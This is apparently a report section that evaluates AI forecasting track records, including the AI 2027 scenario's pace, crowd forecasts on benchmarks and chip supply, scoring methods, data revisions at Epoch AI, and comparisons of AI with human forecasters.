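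### Is the world keeping pace with AI 2027?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario that describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares events with the scenario's numbers and expresses the result as a pace, where 100% means a quantity is growing as fast as in the scenario.

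In February 2026 the overall pace was 58% to 66%, depending on the method of averaging, with each category of prediction weighted equally. The 15 individual predictions averaged 75%, with a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged about 53%.

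The possible exception was the size of the largest training run. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger run than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it could not be sure because companies disclose so little.

An independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario was less favourable about computing power in 2026, finding that increases had mostly come late. It found that predictions about security and the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies were coming true early. It rated 27 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable, so the success rate is 51% across all the predictions or 87% across the 31 with a clear verdict.

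The grade has also changed a lot within a year. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, but it had dropped some older predictions, including those about computing power in late 2025. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, this acceleration came five months earlier than in the scenario. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write both the scenario and the update, had given developments like these a probability of about 4%.

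Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the AI 2027 scenario is well ahead of actual AI progress. It uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably. At OpenAI, this length grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario projected. Naam and METR may both be right, since AI could speed up a company's research considerably while still failing at long tasks when working on its own.

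### Predictions about Washington and Beijing

AI 2027 has been less accurate about China than about computing power. In its chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Communist Party brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes acquiring chips. In August the AI Futures Project judged that this had not happened. Beijing had spent much of the year keeping Nvidia's H200 chips out of the country.

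The scenario did better on China's position. The AI Futures Project still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's computing power. That is compatible with estimates that China would have 3 million to 6 million H100e in mid-to-late 2026, out of about 31 million worldwide. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was also close to one analysis's estimate of seven months. The AI Futures Project did not grade its prediction for the largest Chinese AI company's computing budget because it had too little data.

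Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made bolder political predictions in *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024. He expected the US government to bring the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, with a coalition of democratic allies and trillions of dollars from Congress.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the essay with events up to May 2026 and found that most of its technical and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on track. One of these was that a shortage of power would hold back American data centres more than a shortage of chips. Dubach adds that a careful reader of SemiAnalysis and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of these forecasts.

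The political forecasts have mostly failed so far. The companies have not merged, Congress has not provided trillions of dollars, and Washington has loosened its export controls instead of tightening them. This could change, because the main deadline is at least a year away and Washington tightened some chip rules again in November 2026.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) rates the predictions about the US government more highly. In the scenario, the Pentagon expands its direct contracts with the leading AI company in early 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and in February 2026 the defence secretary labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A judge blocked the designation. FutureSearch compares the dispute with a later passage in the scenario, in which people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs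 or influence.

That comparison is generous, because the scenario describes individuals pushed aside within a project that works closely with the government, while Anthropic was a whole company in open dispute with the government. FutureSearch also helped produce the timeline forecasts behind AI 2027, so its assessment is not independent. It does acknowledge that the accuracy of a story is hard to measure, and that China had been noticeably absent from events.

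Reviewers of Aschenbrenner's essay also found little evidence of a race with China. Harris (2026), in *How did Leo do?*, used Anthropic's model Claude to check the essay's main claims, and added a section on China after readers objected that the first version neglected it. One reader saw no evidence of an arms race. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, but saw little sign of a large state push and pointed out that Beijing was delaying its own companies' access to Nvidia chips.

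### How accurate are crowds?

A larger test covered 2025, but none of its questions were about chips, China or government decisions. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, and Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
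|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
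| Americans who consider technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The crowd was close on most of the technical tests but expected only about half of the revenue. An outdated starting figure explains part of that error, but not all of it. OpenAI and Anthropic were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, and even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. On public opinion, the crowd was off by 1.4 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by about 0.2. The AI Futures Project's largest error in August 2026 was also about public attention to AI.

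The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three related questions are far too few to judge how well a crowd forecasts.

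#### Foretell against the trend line

The best evidence on technology policy comes from CSET's Foretell project. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* compares Foretell's crowd forecasts on 16 questions with projections from past data. For US–China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd's forecast was $510 billion, and the true figure was $560 billion. The crowd was off by $50 billion and the projection by $75 billion, or 0.3 and 0.5 times the width of the projection's 95% interval ($151 billion).

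Across all 16 questions, the crowd's average error was 0.34, compared with about 0.55 for the projections. The crowd was clearly closer on eight questions, the projections were closer on three, and five were ties. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because a crowd no better than the projections would still be closer on at least eight of the 11 untied questions about 11% of the time. Some questions also stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters could have seen part of the answer, although CSET found that this made little difference where it checked.

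Two of the crowd's largest errors were about US Defense Department spending on AI. The crowd expected contracts and grants to exceed the trend, and both fell below it. These errors mattered because both of the futures that Page and colleagues considered most likely included growing Defense Department investment in AI research.

CSET's archived Foretell blog ends in August 2021 and lists no later analysis of accuracy. The platform's results on American chip exports and Chinese lithography add little evidence about accuracy, because each comes from a single resolved question.

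Foretell also tried to learn from its best forecasters. *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020) reports that by November 2020 more than 500 people had accuracy scores, based on 20 questions. With so many people and so few questions, some would reach the top by luck. Forecasters with strong reputations were not always the most accurate. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reports that one Foretell team's Brier score, relative to other forecasters, was four times as good as that of the official "top forecaster" team.

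### Why a high score can mislead

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, which requires judgement, and some of its grades were generous. It predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best one with a tenth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It counted this prediction as correct because of a model that had about a fifth as many parameters as the best one and was slightly less accurate.

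Another hit was the prediction that a large AI company would acquire or build a company making chips for running models. It was based on reports that OpenAI's chief executive was raising money and on the fact that cloud companies were designing their own chips. The writers say they never edit a prediction's wording, but they note in their own list that the 2024 edition broadened this one to "acquires or builds". Counting it as a miss would lower the hardware score from 44% to 31%. Outsiders can make such corrections only because the writers publish their reasons, which many forecasters don't do.

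Partial credit can change a score even more. The 2025 predictions produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The score is 20% if partial hits get no credit, 45% if they get half credit, and 70% if they get full credit.

How accurate a forecast appears also depends on which claims are checked. Harris called revenue the clearest miss in Aschenbrenner's essay. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. Dubach thought Aschenbrenner's optimism about controlling AI looked worst in hindsight. In a third scorecard, posted in the discussion of Harris's review, the only prediction marked wrong was that open-source models would fall behind.

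These hit rates don't measure calibration, which is whether events that a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If two people make the same ten predictions and five come true, both have a hit rate of 50%. But if one gave each prediction a 90% chance and the other gave each a 50% chance, their Brier scores are 0.41 and 0.25. The State of AI Report attaches no probabilities to its predictions, so readers can't measure its calibration.

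Easy questions also raise a score, so a fair test compares the forecasts with a simple rule, such as "nothing changes" for yes-or-no events. Five of the State of AI Report's 69 predictions already followed that rule, including one that no challenger would seriously dent Nvidia's position, and four of the five were hits. Applied to all 69, the rule would have been right 39 times (57%) under a strict standard, which treats a partial as an event that did not happen as described. The report's predictions were right 33 times (48%) under the same standard. With half credit for partials, the report scores 57% and the rule 49%. On the ten predictions that needed a new political step, the rule would have been right nine times under the strict standard.

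The State of AI Report defends its choice of questions by arguing that most of its predictions are about unlikely events, and that predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but tell readers nothing. This is reasonable. Getting 48% right would be impressive if well-informed people had thought each event only 20% likely, but poor if they had thought it 70% likely. The report would need to record such probabilities in advance to show which it was.

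Even a score based on probabilities has to be compared with a baseline. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 for its yes-or-no questions about AI and says that its forecasts clearly beat naive methods. Its score is better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, but if 30% of the questions had resolved as yes, always answering 30% would have scored 0.21, almost the same as Metaculus. For quantities such as trade or chip output, the natural baseline is a continuation of the past trend, as in Foretell's comparison.

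### Totals, companies and single decisions

Forecasts have been most accurate for the growth of computing power across the leading AI companies. This is also one of the easiest quantities to extrapolate, so the accuracy is better evidence of a steady trend than of the forecasters' skill. Forecasts of scores on technical tests were the next most accurate. Forecast dates for individual data centres were usually too early, but often by only a few months.

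Forecasts are less accurate when fewer people control the outcome. The world's computing power is the sum of many companies' purchases, so one company's delay hardly affects the total. Huawei's output depended on a few design choices, and SemiAnalysis' 2025 forecast of its 2026 output was about a fifth of Epoch AI's later estimate. H200 deliveries depended on a few officials in two capitals, and far fewer chips arrived than forecast.

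Political forecasts have sometimes been right about the event but wrong about the date. The State of AI Report's 2018 prediction about access to chipmakers did not come true within its one-year limit. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted limits on chip exports for mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The United States imposed export controls on chips in October 2022, more than three years after the first forecast's deadline and almost two years before Kokotajlo's date. Forecasters who expect such a decision should therefore spread the probability over several years.

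## How is the monitoring kept current?

The AI Digest survey underestimated AI companies' revenue partly because its starting figure was already out of date. Analysts avoid such errors by replacing old data, publishing corrections and revising their forecasts. How often they need to do this depends on what they are measuring.

Figures for steadily growing quantities become outdated at a fairly predictable rate. The world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and at that pace the true total is 10% above any published figure after about five weeks. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a published record is out of date by the same amount after about a month. By early December, the mid-2026 world total of roughly 31 million H100e was five months old, and the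 true figure would have been about 47 million if growth had continued at the same pace.

Other estimates hold for a long time and then suddenly become outdated. A forecast of H200 deliveries to China could look reasonable on 13 January 2026 and be useless a day later, when the instruction to Chinese customs agents became known. The best estimate of the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 stayed at 20 million for almost six years before Gidney cut it to under a million.

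The sources also differ in how often they appear and how late. The delays below are typical, not fixed:

| Source | How often it appears | How late it is |
|---|---|---|
| News reports | Daily | Hours or days, but most of a year for the Shenzhen EUV prototype |
| Customs data | Monthly | One to three months |
| Company accounts | Quarterly | Three to eight weeks after the quarter ends |
| Satellite images | Every few days at 10-metre resolution; a few times a year per site at 30–50 cm | Days, once someone has bought the image |
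| Court cases | Irregularly | Often a year or more after the alleged offence |
| Government plans | Every one to five years | No delay for the plan, but years for evidence that officials carried it out |
| Technical papers | Irregularly | Weeks to a year or more after the work; some results stay secret |

Foretell's question about American chip exports to China illustrates the customs delay. The question covered January to June 2021, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive lists its resolution date as 23 September, 85 days after the period ended. By then, the earliest shipments in the total were almost nine months old.

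### What does "now" mean in a chip count?

The number of chips on a given date depends on whether an analyst counts those that are running, those that designers have sold, or those whose processor wafers are finished. Designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million of these were running, depending on how long chips take to enter service. With a ten-week lag between finished wafers and sales, TSMC had also finished the wafers for about 4 million more, at the pace of early 2026. The count for the end of 2025 could therefore be anywhere from 12 million to 24 million. The low end is the right count for estimating what AI companies could train that week, and the high end for forecasting supply the following spring.

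The delays are uncertain. Epoch AI gives ranges of 8 to 14 weeks for wafers, 6 to 10 for packaging and 8 to 16 for memory.

These delays make the newest quarter the hardest to estimate. To work out how many parts the four main designers used in the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI needed sales for the first quarter of 2026. AMD had published enough to estimate them. For Nvidia, Epoch AI used the $21.4 billion of inventory on the company's books in January 2026:

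1. Attribute 70% to 80% of the inventory to data-centre chips, in line with their share of revenue.
2. Divide by what each chip costs to make, not by its price, because accounts record inventory at cost.
3. Decide which parts the unfinished chips have already used. A chip spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting and then about eight in packaging and final assembly, so Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the unfinished chips already have their memory.

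Google's and Amazon's accounts don't help update the component count, because outside partners manufacture their chips. Epoch AI instead extended the two companies' 2025 trends. The last quarter in such a count is therefore partly a forecast and will probably change.

### Versions and corrections

Epoch AI dates each of its databases, and the dates vary a lot. In early December 2026, it listed its chip sales data as updated on 24 November, but its database of GPU clusters had not changed since 13 March. A recent date does not always mean the underlying data are new. You et al. offer a chip sales file that updates daily, but most of the company accounts behind it are published quarterly.

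Epoch AI also publishes changelogs, which list what it changed and why. The entries for January and March come from Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales, and those for April from Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for chip ownership:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Assumed that Google moved to newer TPUs faster, after advice from experts | Computing power of TPUs up 36%, number of chips up 5% |
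| 29 January | Fixed a bug that had set Nvidia's prices too high | Almost none |
| 23 March | Replaced an inference from Amazon's data centres with Amazon's own figures | Trainium2 chips down from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million |
| 15 April | Corrected stale data on Oracle's chips | World total down by about 1 million H100e, or 5% |
| 30 April | Added chips smuggled into China | Not stated |

The Nvidia bug had little effect because it had been hiding a second error. The prices Epoch AI had meant to use turned out to be too low, since they implied more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently sold. After Epoch AI fixed the code and raised the prices, the count was nearly the same as before.

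The Oracle error arose in the "Other" category of the ownership database, which holds the Nvidia chips not assigned to named companies. Because the figures for Oracle were stale and inconsistent, Epoch AI hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's chips from that category, so it counted about a million H100e twice. Anyone who compared the database's total with the one in the sales database could have noticed the gap, and the correction brought the two totals into line.

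An error of 5% is small next to the uncertainty in the sales data, where the top of a 90% interval is typically twice the bottom. It matters more for calculations that use the total. If a total of 20 million H100e is overstated as 21 million, a company with 5 million appears to have 24% of it instead of 25%. Subtracting the inflated total for the end of 2025 from the 31 million of mid-2026 would give an increase of 10 million H100e in six months instead of 11 million.

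#### How errors spread

A correction doesn't reach people who have already copied the number. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the sales data of 8 January, which predate all the changes in the table. Its figure came from the sales database, so it didn't include the Oracle error, but a reader who finds the article today won't learn about the later revisions to Google's and Amazon's chips. GDELT Cloud, which sells a feed for monitoring world events, also copies Epoch AI's datasets. It loads them offline, so its customers get a correction only after someone reloads them.

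A forecaster might then find the same total in a database, a news story and a paid feed, and mistake it for three independent measurements. Suppose ten monitors each publish an estimate with the same typical error. If their errors were independent, averaging the estimates would cut the error by about two-thirds. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, because most of the monitors relied on one source, averaging would cut it by only 9%, and the ten estimates would be about as informative as 1.2 independent ones.

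Analysts should record the version date of each figure they use and list the calculations that depend on it. Then, when a changelog entry appears, they can tell which of their results to redo.

### When should a forecast change?

A probability can become outdated even when nothing happens. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that Beijing will allow unrestricted imports of a certain chip within a year, and assumes the same chance each month until it does. If six months pass without approval, the chance of approval in the remaining six is only about 16%. A forecaster who leaves the number at 30% is in effect predicting that approval has become more likely in each remaining month.

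Tournaments penalise forecasters who fail to update their forecasts. RAND's platform scored a forecast every day until the forecaster replaced it or quit the question, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Analysts can choose in advance which events should trigger a review. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Lennart Heim says he reads the news for "signposts" to watch for later, and sometimes decides that a development justifies an immediate update. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists alerts that the platform issued when the crowd's forecast moved sharply, including one on Chinese chip production in November 2022. These alerts come only after many forecasters have noticed something. Nvidia's quarterly accounts, a new Huawei roadmap or a change in customs instructions would prompt a review sooner.

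An expiry date prompts a review of an estimate even if the triggers miss a change. If a user can tolerate an error of 10%, the estimate of the world's total AI chips should expire after about five weeks. The estimate of smuggled chips can last longer, because the top of its 90% interval is more than five times the bottom, and a few months of change would be small compared with that range.

#### Do frequent updates help?

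Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence in *Small steps to accuracy*. They used data from a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Their main sample was 515 people who forecast independently on 481 questions, most of them geopolitical, with a median duration of 81 days. They measured how often each person revised a forecast, by how much, and how often the person re-entered the old number. They then randomly split the questions into two halves and tested whether these habits in one half predicted accuracy in the other, repeating this with 50 different splits.

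A typical untrained forecaster had a Brier score of 0.18. The table gives the predicted scores for people one standard deviation below and above the average on each habit. The study's scale runs from 0 to 2, so its scores are halved here to match the scale used earlier:

| Habit | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1: score 0.195 | 2.8: score 0.165 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points: score 0.165 | 31 points: score 0.195 |
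| Share of forecasts re-entered unchanged | 1%: score 0.175 | 37%: score 0.185 |

Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, updated their forecasts more often and in smaller steps than the main sample. Once they had that status and worked in teams, they made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample.

People who made small revisions were already more accurate on their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Their accuracy is therefore not a reason for other forecasters to force themselves to make small revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts with revisions 20% to 30% larger, the scores improved by 0.3%, so if anything people had revised by slightly too little. By contrast, people who revised often started out no more accurate than anyone else, but how often they revised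 was the best predictor of an accurate final forecast.

The study also included an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned about half the participants an hour of training. The training improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%. According to Scientific American, it also led people to revise their forecasts more often and in smaller steps, although it was not designed to do so.

Analysts should check for new evidence often and revise their forecasts according to how strong it is. A customs ban, for example, justifies a large revision. It is unknown whether these habits also help with questions that stay open for years, such as when a quantum computer will break RSA.

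### What do AI systems contribute?

In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, an April 2025 report for the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Alan Turing Institute, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, mainly because such events are rare and poorly recorded, and often depend on the decisions of a few individuals. They thought AI was more useful for collecting and translating documents, spotting anomalies in places analysts rarely watch, and working out what might follow a shock.

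AI systems now do those jobs and also make forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how the best systems combine language models from different companies. The models investigate separate parts of a question, collect data and debate the answer. Mantic, a British startup, also gives its system paywalled specialist datasets.

Metaculus has compared a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best AI systems since 2024, using the same questions for both. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest scores on 1 December. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans did better:

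| Period | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The April 2025 judgement thus dates from when AI systems were far behind. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to show that either team is better. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. The choice of system also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 systems scored −12.1. In the Metaculus Cup, a public contest with hundreds of entrants, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in September 2026.

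In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a more disputed comparison, reporting that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It also suspected that the AI systems were copying prediction markets. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

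*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives this some support, finding that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price supplied with the question. But Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which has since almost disappeared.

These contests are weaker evidence about some of the questions that matter most here. Many forecasts about chips are conditional, such as how many Huawei could make if Washington relaxed its memory controls. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when researchers tested them about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Top forecasters, human and AI, have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that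 year, and it did.

AI forecasters go out of date too. In one benchmark cited in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), language models' accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions over four years as their training data aged. Letting them search for news reduced the loss but didn't remove it. Some also mistake an open question for a resolved one and answer with near certainty. Because they mostly use the same news and databases, ten AI forecasts that agree may all rely on one source.

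### What is lost when a platform closes

In January 2022 Foretell, the crowd forecasting project described earlier, became part of INFER, which a University of Maryland laboratory ran with the software company Cultivate Labs, according to CSET. In February 2024 RAND and Cultivate Labs formed a partnership to rebrand INFER, and RAND launched it under its new name that September, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). In May 2025 RAND (2025) still said that it wanted the initiative to become the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions, but the programme has since ended.

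The RAND Forecasting Initiative archive keeps the accuracy rankings and 298 scored questions, and shows how the crowd's forecast on each question changed over time. The platform published 409 questions and collected 183,752 written explanations from 3,433 forecasters. The archive does not show individual forecasts, so researchers can't use it to test new ways of combining them.

The inability to revise forecasts matters most for questions with distant deadlines. The crowd's 45% chance that a Chinese organisation would make factory-ready EUV machines before 2030 dates from November 2024, a year before the public learned of the Shenzhen prototype. People can still quote that forecast, even though participants can no longer revise it on the platform. Repeating a question in the same words each year also shows how opinion changes, and a new platform with new participants can't fill the gap in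 that series.

Track records take years to rebuild. To tell whether events that a crowd calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time rather than 60%, an analyst needs about 84 such forecasts. RAND's platform scored an average of 43 questions in each of its seven seasons, so this would take at least two seasons even if the crowd said 70% every time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, both because track records take so long to build and because nobody can check a forecaster's record on artificial general intelligence itself. The platform's closure also affects tests of AI forecasters, because ForecastBench drew its questions about real-world events from four platforms, including RAND's.

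A database is easier to hand over than a crowd of forecasters. Epoch AI lets anyone who credits it reuse its chip sales data, and it publishes the code for its main models, so another organisation could continue the count if Epoch AI stopped.
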